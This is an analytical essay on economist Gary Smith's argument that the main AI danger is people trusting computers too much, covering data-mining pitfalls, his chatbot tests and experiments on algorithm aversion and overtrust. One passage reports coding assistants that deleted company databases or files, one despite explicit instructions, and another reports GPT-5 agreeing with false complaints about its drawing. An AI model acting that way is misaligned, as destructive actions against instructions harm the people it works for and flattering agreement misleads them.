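# Gary Smith's claim that the real danger of AI is trusting computers too much

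## What Smith claims and the statistical argument behind it

Gary Smith is an economist who argues that the main danger of artificial intelligence (AI) is that people trust it too much. He says computers calculate superbly and find statistical patterns faster than any human, but cannot tell whether a pattern makes sense. People nonetheless take them for superior minds and let them decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. Overtrust here means relying on a computer's answer when doing so leads to worse decisions than the available alternative. Smith thinks the more famous fear, that superintelligent machines will some day enslave or eliminate humans, is misplaced.

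Smith is an emeritus professor at Pomona College in California. In *Generative AI*, a Pomona College interview from the time of the language model GPT-3, he says he has taught investing for 50 years, and ThinkAdvisor's *Don't Trust Computers to Pick Stocks* (2018) describes him as a multimillionaire through his own investments. Several of his twenty books deal with bad statistics, and *The AI Delusion* (2018) applied that criticism to AI. He also writes for Mind Matters, a news site of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, where he is a senior fellow. The center's stated outlook is "human exceptionalism", the view that humans differ in kind from everything else, including machines. This gives the center a reason to favor Smith's conclusion, but his statistical argument does not depend on that view, and he has also published it in academic journals.

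### The claim and its variants

In *The AI Delusion*, Smith wrote that "the real danger is not that computers are smarter than us" but that we believe they are and so let them "make important decisions for us". The earliest exactly dated use of the claim is in a Claremont McKenna College announcement, also titled *The AI Delusion* (2018), for a dinner talk on 18 September that year. No use by Smith before 2018 is known.

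Later versions stress different parts of the sentence. In the autumn of 2018, Smith told Pomona College Magazine that we think computers are smarter than us and added "And that's not the case", stating outright what he had only implied before. Two months after the talk, ThinkAdvisor left out the belief that computers are smarter and reported the danger as humans trusting computers with important decisions. Smith then settled on a short form that keeps the belief but omits the decisions. It was the subtitle of Mind Matters' *Computers' Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous* in August 2019, and it ended the same essay when his book's publisher reran it that December. He repeated it in Mind Matters' *Computer Intelligence Versus Human Intelligence* in January 2026, introducing it with "It is still true".

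Janelle Shane, a writer known for her comic experiments with neural networks, made almost the same claim as Smith in November 2019. Slashdot's *The Dangers of 'Black Box' AI* quoted her as saying the danger is that "we think that AI is smarter than it is" and trust its decisions too much.

Smith's full sentence makes four claims: computers are not smarter than us, people believe they are, this belief leads people to hand computers important decisions, and the real danger is harm from those decisions rather than from machines that outwit us. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others. People might trust a program too much even if it beats human experts at a task. They may also delegate decisions without believing the program is clever, as when a manager uses one because it is quick. In *"People analytics" embeds old cultural problems in new mathematical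 models* (2013), a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil expected hiring software to save its users time whether or not it chose well. Such delegation was certainly under way by then. Ask The Headhunter (2014) quoted a recruiting executive at Xerox Services as saying that "some of our hiring managers don't even want to interview anymore" and wanted only the people with the highest scores.

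In Mind Matters' *AI Is Still a Delusion*, from June 2024, Smith offered what he called "My one-liner for The AI Delusion", which says that people trust computers "to make decisions they should not be trusted to make". The Pomona College interview has the same phrase. This version cannot be false, because trusting a computer with a decision that it should not be trusted with is a mistake whatever computers can or cannot do. The 2018 wording, about "important decisions", could be false. The substance of the later version therefore depends on which decisions Smith means, and he lists hiring, approving loans, setting insurance premiums, and deciding bail, prison sentences and parole. He calls such decisions, when they rest on patterns mined from data, "fundamentally unreliable and often discriminatory".

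Whether each item belongs on the list depends on what would replace the computer. A reader commenting on O'Neil's post argued that résumés with black-sounding names already draw fewer interviews, so hiring software would only have to improve on current hiring.

### Patterns in random numbers

Smith came to AI from the stock market, where people have long searched old prices for rules that would have made money. He uses "data mining" to mean searching large amounts of data for statistical patterns without a prior theory of what to expect. Investors who do this find many patterns. In *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms*, Smith (2019) describes the Super Bowl indicator, which holds that American stocks rise in years when the championship is won by a team from the National Football Conference or one with roots in the old National Football League. Leonard Koppett, the journalist who devised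 it in 1978, meant it as a joke about correlation and causation. Smith also cites a 2011 study of nearly 10 million tweets, which reported that a rise in "calm" words often preceded a rise in the Dow Jones average by up to six days. The researchers had tried seven measures of mood and several different delays, and the lead author admitted to having no explanation for the result.

Smith regards AI as data mining with more computing power, or "data mining on steroids". He worries most about coincidental patterns, which arise by chance in one set of data and will not hold in fresh data.

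To demonstrate the problem, Smith invented 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered a heart attack, and used a random number generator to set how much each had spent in 100 categories. None of the variables were related, yet the people without heart attacks had "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products. Smith argues that a human will scoff at this result because nobody can think of a way for paper towels to prevent heart attacks. A program that ranks variables by statistical strength will keep both, because it doesn't understand what a heart attack or a paper towel is.

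Some arithmetic shows why he could count on such a result. Smith's essay gives no threshold, so suppose, for illustration, that the analyst uses the common 5% significance level, at which a useless variable passes the test one time in twenty. Then 100 useless variables will yield about 5 false discoveries. The chance that all 100 fail the test is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one false discovery is about 99.4%.

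Smith makes the same point with coins. In ten flips of a fair coin, he writes, there is a 46% chance of a streak of four or more heads or four or more tails. Most people would guess lower. Counting the sequences without such a streak confirms the figure. Each consists entirely of runs of one, two or three flips, so its run lengths form an ordered sum of ones, twos and threes that totals 10. For totals of 1, 2 and 3 there are 1, 2 and 4 such sums. Each later count is the sum of the previous three, because the last run must have one of the three lengths, and this gives 7, 13, 24, 44, 81, 149 and finally 274 for a total of 10. The first run can be heads or tails, so 2 × 274 = 548 sequences have no streak of four. The remaining 476 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences have one, which is about 46%.

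Statisticians already knew about this problem. INFORMS (2016), the professional society for operations research, had warned analysts that bigger data sets make bogus discoveries a bigger hazard, using a supposed finding about orange cars as an example. In *Data mining fool's gold*, Smith (2020) concedes that data mining "sometimes discovers useful relationships". But he argues that the number of patterns one could find has grown enormously relative to the number worth finding, so any given find is increasingly likely to be worthless.

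### The teal web page and the manga site

Smith's 2019 essay, which Oxford University Press reran as *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, describes a real company that tested several background colors for its web page in nearly 100 countries. Teal did better than blue among British customers, so the company switched the British page to teal, and sales went down. With that many countries, some color was bound to beat the usual one somewhere by luck. The case is a clear example of a coincidental pattern, though Smith does not name the company or give sales figures. It is a weaker example of trusting a computer, because people could see exactly what the finding was and chose to believe it.

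Smith's other case is hiring software that found several good programmers visiting a Japanese manga site and "decided" that visitors to the site were likely to be good programmers. The company's chief scientist admitted that the relationship was not causal but defended it as a strong correlation. She also said that the program constantly changed its variables as correlations came and went. Smith takes this as a sign that the correlations were worth little to begin with, because causal relationships, he says, would persist.

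The story comes from journalist Don Peck's 2013 article in The Atlantic, reposted on Steemit as *They're Watching You at Work*. Peck's version is more favorable to the company, a start-up called Gild. Gild scored programmers mainly on their published code and the advice they gave other programmers. The manga site was a minor factor among dozens that only "nudges" a score upward, and Gild used it only while the correlation lasted. Peck also reports a database of 6 million programmers, rather than "several." If a large share of them were included in the comparison, luck alone is a poor explanation for a clear correlation, because chance differences shrink as the sample grows.

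A correlation can also be useful without being causal. Perhaps the manga site attracted people of a certain age and set of interests, and that group happened to contain many good programmers. Visits to the site would then predict skill for as long as it kept that audience. In *Step away from stepwise*, Smith (2018) acknowledges such proxies, giving education as a rough proxy for income, but excludes them from his simulations to isolate pure coincidence. That is sensible in a simulation, but real data are full of proxies, and in his remarks on the manga site he treats "not causal" as though it meant "coincidental". A proxy has its own dangers (this one might favor young men, for example), but they differ from the danger in the heart-attack example.

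### Why a black box hides the error

A black box is a system whose users cannot see how it reached its answer. Smith's remedy for coincidental patterns is human judgment, and a black box prevents people from using it. If the heart-attack program reported only a risk score, nobody would know that the score was based on paper towels, so nobody could reject it for that reason. Smith has the same complaint about the models that American courts consult on bail, sentencing and parole. Some firms advertise the lack of human interference. Smith quotes a 2017 hedge fund prospectus that promised to eliminate "any subjectivity of the manager".

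Smith's own examples suggest that scoffing gives limited protection. After Koppett published his Super Bowl joke, two finance professors who knew what football was still wrote it up in the Journal of Finance as a highly significant relationship that investors could have profited from. People are also good at inventing reasons after the fact. If the heart-attack data had been real, someone would surely have suggested that buyers of small appliances cook at home and eat better, and might even have been right. Seeing the patterns a computer relies on lets people reject the absurd ones, but plausible coincidences still get through.

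O'Neil gave another reason why errors stay hidden, which applies even to software whose workings are open. Hiring software, she wrote, is very unlikely to "actively fail". An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how those it rejected would have performed. If the program passes over excellent candidates, the firm gets more people like those it already has and hardly notices. Similarly, lenders cannot see whether a refused applicant would have defaulted, and judges cannot see whether a jailed defendant would have skipped bail. A bad trading rule is easier to detect because it loses money within weeks.

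### Testing on fresh data

The obvious objection to Smith is that statisticians solved this problem long ago. They set aside part of the data, search the rest for patterns, and check whether those patterns also hold in the part they set aside. Most coincidental patterns fail this test. It also works on black boxes, because it needs only their predictions. Peck describes such a test at the oil company Shell, which had about 1,400 people who had once submitted business ideas play video games made by a start-up called Knack. Shell told Knack how three-quarters of them had fared, and Knack used only the game play to predict how the rest had fared. The top tenth in Knack's ranking were the people whose ideas had gone furthest. O'Neil replied that the program had learned whom Shell's committees tend to favor, not who has good ideas. That is a fair criticism, but in making it O'Neil concedes that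 the pattern was real.

Smith agrees that it is "always a good idea to test a model with fresh data", and his simulations show how much this can reveal. *Step away from stepwise* examines stepwise regression, a procedure that builds a prediction formula by adding the most statistically significant variable, then the next, until no remaining variable qualifies. In each run, five variables influenced the outcome and the rest were random noise. Smith built the formula on 100 observations and tested it on 100 more, repeating this a million times for each setting.

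| Candidate variables | Share of chosen variables that were useless | Average error on the data used | Average error on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 15.45 | 16.87 |
| 50 | 37.1% | 14.42 | 18.07 |
| 100 | 59.9% | 12.82 | 19.92 |
| 200 | 84.6% | 7.76 | 22.27 |
| 500 | 96.3% | 0.00 | 29.89 |

As the number of candidate variables grows, the formula fits the original data better but predicts fresh data worse. With 500 candidates, it typically includes about 97 variables for 100 observations, enough to fit the data perfectly and predict almost nothing. The set-up implies that always guessing the average would give an error of about 21, so from 200 candidates on, the formula does worse than that guess. But the last column is also the best evidence for the objection, because anyone who tested the formula on fresh data would see the error jump from zero to 30 and discard the formula.

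Testing on held-back data gives less protection when the analyst discards each variable that fails and keeps trying others until one passes. At the 5% level, a useless variable has a 1 in 400 chance of passing two independent tests. If an analyst starts with 100 useless variables, an average of 0.25 will pass both tests, and the chance that at least one does is about 22%, compared with 99.4% for a single test. If the analyst starts with 10,000, an average of 25 will pass both. *Out-of-sample data snooping*, a blog post on forecasting, makes the same point with 1,000 random variables and concludes that holding back a third of the data works "only up to a certain extent".

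Smith's stock-market experiment produced such survivors. He generated 100 random variables and had a computer fit 9,900 two-variable models (4,950 distinct pairs, each counted in both orders) to the daily level of the S&P 500 stock index in 2016. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual index. Smith invites the reader to imagine that its two variables are the daily temperatures in Curtin, Australia, and Antelope, Montana, before revealing that they are random noise. On 2017 data the model's correlation was −0.54, so a test on fresh data was enough to reject it. The average correlation across all the models fell from 0.73 to 0.02. But of the 129 models with correlations above 0.90 in 2016, six had even higher correlations in 2017. An algorithm told to keep any model that fit both years well would have kept those six, even though they were also built from random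 variables and were just as useless for prediction.

The example is somewhat biased in Smith's favor. Pairs of series made of independent daily numbers would have shown an average correlation below 0.1 with a year of prices, far below 0.73. His random series must therefore have drifted up and down as stock prices do, and drifting series correlate by chance far more often than independent numbers do. Careful analysts work with daily changes in price, which would make them much harder to fool.

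Analysts can also correct for repeated searching. An analyst with 100 candidates can require a significance level of 0.05% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of any false discovery back down to about 5%. Or the analyst can set aside another set of data and use it once, after the search is over. Both methods depend on an honest record of how many patterns the analyst tried and how often they looked at the data they had set aside. A court or an employer that buys a black box with an impressive validation score cannot check that record from the score alone.

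## How Smith restated the claim after ChatGPT

The software that Smith criticized in 2018 gave users a score without showing the reasons. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to predict and generate text. It offers well-written reasons for almost anything. Smith kept his conclusion but needed a new explanation of why people trust such a program. In ThinkAdvisor's *ChatGPT Use Could Spell Disaster for Advisors* (2023), he said that users seem to be "talking with a really smart human", and that many therefore think computers have become smarter than humans.

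His account of the errors changed too. The paper-towel pattern in his earlier argument was a coincidence, but the patterns in an LLM are mostly real, since the word "down" does often follow "fell". In Salon's *An AI that can "write" is feeding delusions* (2023), Smith objects that a program can learn this without knowing what either word means. He uses "understanding" to mean knowing what words mean and how they relate to the real world, which is different from producing correct answers. He thinks a program without it cannot tell truth from falsehood, or a meaningful correlation from a coincidental one, which connects this argument to his earlier one. When he asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, about the correlation between how much water forks get and how fast they grow, it answered "Meaningful". He admitted cherry-picking this example.

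### The ELIZA effect and the Scrabble champion

Smith attributes the new kind of trust to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with human intelligence and feeling because it converses like a person. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning the user's remarks into questions. People told it their secrets even though they knew it was a program. In a January 2026 essay for Mind Matters, Smith adds that some psychiatrists wanted to use ELIZA with real patients, which shocked Weizenbaum. *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?*, his latest known article, published by Mind Matters in June 2026, applies the same explanation to experts. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had said he thinks AI may already be conscious, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who advised people to instruct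 chatbots to "Never hallucinate or make anything up".

The ELIZA effect explains how people could overrate a chatbot, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a truly intelligent program would make the same impression.

Smith therefore also needs an example of high performance without understanding, and his favorite is Nigel Richards, a Scrabble player from New Zealand. Richards won the French-language world championship in 2015 without speaking French and, according to Language Log's *God of Scrabble*, later won a Spanish title without speaking Spanish. Smith was already using the comparison in Mind Matters' *The Great American Novel Will Not be Written by a Computer* (2021), and he applied it to chatbots in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022).

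Richards is a good counterexample to the idea that winning proves understanding. Hinton holds a version of that idea, arguing that a program can only become really good at predicting the next word by understanding what people are saying. But Scrabble rewards spelling alone. Richards could not answer a letter written in French, and an LLM could. *AI as Wiley E. Coyote, and a funny thing about Worstfish* (2023) quotes a critique along these lines by Erwin Mayer, who runs an investment company. He asks how LLMs could answer precise prompts better than most humans if they did not understand words. The comparison is also awkward for Smith's practical advice, because a French Scrabble team that turned Richards down for knowing no French would be making a mistake.

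### Bears, coins and car loans

Smith supports his premise by asking chatbots simple questions and publishing their replies. The table lists the main tests since ChatGPT's release, by date of publication.

| Date | Model | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ChatGPT | How many bears have Russians sent into space? | About 49, with names and an invented reference (the true number is zero) |
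| February 2023 | ChatGPT | The Monty Hall puzzle with ten doors instead of three | Three attempts, three different wrong answers |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini, Copilot | Is it better to borrow for one year at 9% or ten years at 1%? | All three chose the 9% loan |
| June 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini, Copilot | How many weighings will identify the heavier of two coins? | Two answers included a third coin; the other put both coins on the same side of the scale |
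| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Does rotating a tic-tac-toe board before play make the game harder for humans? | Yes, and most of all a turn to the right |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Should I finance a $24,000 car for one year at 10% or 20 years at 1%? | The 10% loan, if the buyer can afford the payments |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Draw a possum with five labeled body parts | Four labels were wrong |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Several false complaints about the labels on a drawing | It agreed with them and offered corrections |

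The bear example comes from *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI* in Mind Matters. GPT-3's answer in the Pomona College interview was 52, and by June 2024 Smith had also collected answers of 5, 27, 32 and 56 from ChatGPT. Two of the bear names ChatGPT gave, Belka and Strelka, belonged to dogs that the Soviet Union sent into orbit in 1960, so ChatGPT had combined real facts into a false answer.

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks a door, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch. With three doors, switching wins two times in three, and ChatGPT got this right. Smith does not say how many doors the host opens in the ten-door version. If the host opens one, switching to one of the eight others wins 11.25% of the time, and if the host opens eight, switching wins 90% of the time. ChatGPT's answers for ten doors were 12.5%, 71.1% and 87.5%. When it answered 12.5%, it also advised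 against switching, wrongly claiming that 1/8 is less than 1/10.

The coin puzzle, which Smith published in Mind Matters, needs only one weighing. Gemini answered one, so anyone who graded only the number would have marked it correct. But it proposed weighing both coins together against another object, which cannot tell them apart.

Smith's most formal test appears in *LLMs Can't Be Trusted for Financial Advice* (2024), published in the Journal of Financial Planning. He gave 11 financial prompts to three LLMs and found the answers authoritative in tone but "riddled with arithmetic and critical-thinking mistakes". *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt* (2024), published in Mind Matters a month earlier, reports similar results from prompts he ran once each. ChatGPT calculated an 11,878% return on a life insurance policy. Gemini calculated an effective rent of $2,422 for a retirement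 community that charges $3,500 a month plus $316,000 up front, as if the up-front fee were a discount. Over a ten-year stay, the fee adds about $2,630 a month even without interest, for a total of about $6,130.

The car loan example in Mind Matters' *What Kind of a "PhD-level Expert" Is ChatGPT 5.0?* is more instructive, because the wrong answer looks right. The one-year loan costs about $2,110 a month and $1,320 in total interest. The 20-year loan costs about $110 a month and $2,490 in total interest. GPT-5 compared the interest totals and preferred the one-year loan. But a buyer who takes the 20-year loan keeps about $2,000 a month during the first year and can invest it. Smith correctly calculates that any return above 0.48% makes the longer loan better. Some of his readers, told that there was an error, checked GPT-5's arithmetic, found it nearly right and missed the mistake.

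PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The figure does not measure how many gained money, or how the same people would have done with other advice.

### What a printed failure can show

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" on any topic. A single failure, such as the mislabeled possum, is enough to contradict a claim that broad, but Smith's examples don't show how often GPT-5 fails. He stresses that he gave it only three prompts in August 2025 and reported all of them. If he had drawn them at random from a pool of questions, three failures would be evidence that GPT-5 fails on more than 37% of that pool, because a model that fails 37% of the time would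 fail all three in only about 5% of cases. But Smith wrote the prompts himself after years of studying where LLMs go wrong, so the results apply to questions he expects to be hard for LLMs, which are not what users mostly ask.

Smith's tests also don't settle whether other models share the fault. *Chatbot still can't handle tic-tac-toe* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, endorsed the tic-tac-toe test, and its readers tried it themselves. When one reader got GPT-5 to reason for 27 seconds, it replied that an empty board looks exactly the same after it is rotated. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the joke immediately. "GPT-5" was several models of very different quality. Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, complained that users sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation. In *Blueberry Hill*, Healy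 (2025) reports that he got a wrong count of the b's in "blueberry" while his student got the right one. These differences weaken Smith's tests as evidence about what AI can do but strengthen his warning to ordinary users, who may not know which model has answered them.

Smith once read too much into a few replies. In March 2022 he repeated questions that GPT-3 had answered absurdly in January, such as whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got sensible answers. It also failed new questions one day and passed them the next. He inferred that OpenAI's contractors were rewriting bad answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI denied this to a reporter and that Smith acknowledged his mistake. The contractors had written examples for post-training, which makes a model's answers more accurate and useful after it has learned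 to predict text. A commenter suggested that Smith had been "fooled by randomness" and had seen a pattern in chance variation, since GPT-3 chooses its words partly at random and gives both good and bad answers to the same question.

Smith now concedes that post-training makes LLMs more accurate and useful, though not intelligent (*Intelligence Requires More Than Following Instructions*, Mind Matters, 2025). Smith (2025) argues that trainers can teach an LLM to handle specific loans but cannot prepare it for subtle variations. The loan tests fit this view, since GPT-5 failed in August 2025 on nearly the same question that three weaker models had failed 16 months earlier.

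### If you know the answer, you don't need to ask

Smith derives an "inescapable dilemma" from such failures: if you know the answer, you do not need an LLM, and if you do not know it, you cannot trust one. This overlooks people who do not know the answer but can recognize it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, regardless of who or what suggested the numbers.

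A commenter on Gelman's blog made this objection from experience. He uses LLMs to write code for charts because he can never remember the commands, but he can see at once whether the chart is what he wanted. Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a reader must trust the checker and the statement of the theorem, but not the LLM. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, the kind of mistake that proof checkers catch.

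Tests do something similar for ordinary code, but they catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Smith's readers had the same trouble with the car loan when they checked the arithmetic but not the reasoning. A check also has to happen before the damage is done. In Mind Matters' *AI Is a Long Way From Replacing Software Coders* (2025), Smith and the technology writer Jeffrey Funk describe two coding assistants that deleted company databases or files, one of them despite explicit instructions.

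Factual claims are often quick to check, but people have to check them. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper. The summary included a finding that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the paper had not studied memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the paper, which illustrates Smith's dilemma, but he also says that asking for the original source and looking at it takes about two minutes. Even someone who agrees with Smith about meaning can reject the dilemma. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the thesis in its title but still concludes that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from those outputs.

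The dilemma still applies when checking an answer is as hard as finding it, or when the only way to check it is to wait and see what happens, as is the case with much legal advice.

### AI lawyers

In February 2026, Smith responded to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had predicted that AI would fully automate most of the work of lawyers and other professionals within 12 to 18 months. Mind Matters' *AI-Lawyers Will Have Fools for Clients* mentions invented citations in court filings, but its main argument is about judgment. A defense lawyer whose client has been offered a plea bargain must weigh the evidence, the jury, the prosecutor and how the client would come across as a witness. No database contains the probability of acquittal in that case, so the lawyer must estimate it subjectively. Smith argues that no amount of training could prepare an LLM to do this reliably.

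A reader gave the article to GPT-5.2 and sent Smith its critique. The critique supported him on Suleyman's timetable and on the difference between passing a law school admission test and practicing law, but disputed his claim of impossibility. According to the critique, people also estimate probabilities from rules of thumb and experience, a model trained on thousands of plea negotiations and verdicts might do so "surprisingly well", and markets pay for performance whether or not the model understands. Smith called the critique "impressive", according to the computer scientist George Montañez, who received it through Smith's mailing list and replied in Mind Matters' *Of Logic and Lawyers*.

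Montañez accepts that the answer was good but denies that it shows understanding. He writes that one good answer is an anecdote, and that this one was not a hard case because the training data surely included Smith's own books and many essays that accuse someone of overreaching. He thinks failures reveal more, because an LLM produces right and wrong answers by the same mechanism. In his example, ChatGPT recommended walking to a car wash 100 meters away and did not recognize that the car would still be at home until the user pointed it out. Montañez concludes that LLMs follow statistical association, whereas real inference moves from true premises to conclusions by justified steps.

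Smith is right that a correct answer can come from a bad process, as Gemini's coin answer did. But his argument from failures would also show that humans cannot see, since the optical illusions he compares them to come from the same mechanism as correct vision. Computer-checked proofs also meet his standard for inference fairly well, because every step in them is justified. He could reply that the LLM does not understand the steps, which may be true but gives a reader no reason to doubt the theorem.

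The lawyer's client needs to know whose estimates are better. Nobody in this exchange compared an LLM's forecasts of verdicts with those of experienced lawyers, so Smith's claim about what LLMs "cannot" do and GPT-5.2's claim about what they "might" do both remain untested. Suleyman's deadline runs to August 2027.

### The record to December 2026

Smith proposed a sensible standard in February 2023, when he wrote that the relevant question was whether computers "have the competence to be trusted to perform specific tasks". He considered arguments over definitions of intelligence a distraction. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* supports this view by criticizing the habit of ranking humans and machines on a single scale. However, Smith's expectations about some specific tasks have not held up.

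In the January 2026 essay, Smith discussed two programs that supposedly made scientific discoveries. BACON, from the 1980s, rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law, among others. AI Feynman, from 2020, rediscovered 100 equations from a physics textbook. Smith objected that humans already knew the answers and had done the hard part by giving both programs the relevant variables. He noted that neither program had discovered a new law.

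That was fair to BACON and AI Feynman, but they showed little about what AI could do by 2026. Two months earlier, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) had presented new research-level results alongside rediscoveries. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, according to Vassilevska Williams, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Part of Smith's objection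 still holds, because these results are theorems rather than laws of physics and people chose the problems, but the other part fails because nobody knew the proofs beforehand. The proofs also contradict his June 2024 statement that LLMs "cannot do logical reasoning", unless reasoning requires more than producing valid proofs of unsolved problems.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contained solutions to or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had received, or about 9%.

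A similar change has occurred in software. In their August 2025 article, Smith and Funk suggested that the hours LLMs save in writing code "may well be swamped" by days of debugging. They cited a trial by the evaluation group METR in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools saved time. Fourteen months later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 and that daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, 2026). Smith could answer that volume is a poor measure of value. In his June 2026 article, he described how some technology companies ranked employees by how much text they ran through LLMs, and developers responded by requesting code for imaginary projects. Still, it is hard to believe that a company would have an LLM write nine-tenths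 of its code if debugging took up the time saved. The narrower claim that LLMs need human supervision on complex work has held up better, since Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it.

The Remote Labor Index addresses Smith's question about competence more directly, because it measures finished work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even at 41.3%, a client who accepted all of the agent's work unchecked would get work below a professional's standard more than half the time.

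## Whether people trust computers too much

Counting how often people follow computers is not enough to test Smith's premise, because accepting an AI agent's work unchecked is overtrust only if the alternative is better. People can also undertrust computers, which means ignoring a computer's answer when following it would have led to better decisions.

Whether always following a machine is a bad habit depends on the machine and the task. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 decisions right on her own. She would get 10 fewer right if she always followed a machine that gets 60 right, but she would give up the chance to get 20 more right if she ignored a machine that gets 90 right.

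It also depends on whether she can tell good answers from bad. If her errors and the weaker machine's errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of decisions, so she would be right in 88% if she could always pick the right answer when either of them had it. Even a machine worse than its user can therefore help her a lot. If she cannot tell which answer is right, the best she can do is work out whether she or the machine is right more often and always use that one's answer.

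Smith supports the premise that people trust computers too much mainly with anecdotes, such as stories of people confiding in ELIZA. Psychologists have tested the premise in experiments, and for a long time most of them expected to find that people trust computers too little.

### Before and after people see a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. The participants then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model's forecasts were better, and choosing them would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model make 15 forecasts, including its errors, chose it less often than people who had never seen it work. The same happened when participants ranked American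 states by number of airline passengers, where the human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. Most of the participants who saw both the human and the model forecasts had seen the model do better.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice of 163 pounds and let them revise their guesses. People who were told that the advice came from an algorithm moved, on average, 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice. Those who were told that it came from earlier participants moved 30%. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

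The man weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had moved their estimates further toward the advice. People can prefer a computer's advice to a person's and still trust it too little.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who also hadn't seen a mistake preferred the model or were about evenly split. People's preference also depends on what they compare the computer with. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% bet on an algorithm over a stranger's estimate, but only 66% bet on it over their own. These people believed the computer was the better forecaster, as Smith says people do, and for that task they were right. But *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings split about equally.

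### Following a chatbot that is wrong

The algorithms in those studies gave only a number, while an LLM's output can also include arguments for its answer. Recent experiments have tested how people respond when that answer is wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues gave students science and logic questions with two possible answers, then had them discuss five of the questions with an LLM. For the first four, the researchers told the LLM to defend only right answers with some students and only wrong answers with others. On the fifth, they had it contradict every student. The table shows how often students switched to the LLM's answer on the fifth question.

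| Student's first answer to the last question | Told the correct answer after each question? | Switched after an LLM that had been right four times | Switched after an LLM that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (106 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct (97 students) | No | 38% | 48% |

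The unsure students lost little by switching because they had been close to guessing. In the first experiment, they were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% after it. The last two rows show real overtrust, since those students had the right answer, were about 95% sure of it, and gave it up for a false one. Students who learned the correct answers as they went along became much more careful with a bad LLM. Those who did not learn them followed a bad LLM about as readily as a good one (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance).

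Belief that computers are smarter than people explains only part of this. Other students in the third experiment saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" stating the answer. The message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for the conversations, so much of the effect came from the arguing. LLMs are also better than people at arguing for falsehoods. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people of false answers 63% of the time, compared with 33% for human advisors. For true answers, the rates were 78% and 65%. But ordinary assistants are not instructed to defend wrong answers, so these figures show how people react to confident bad advice, not how often they receive it.

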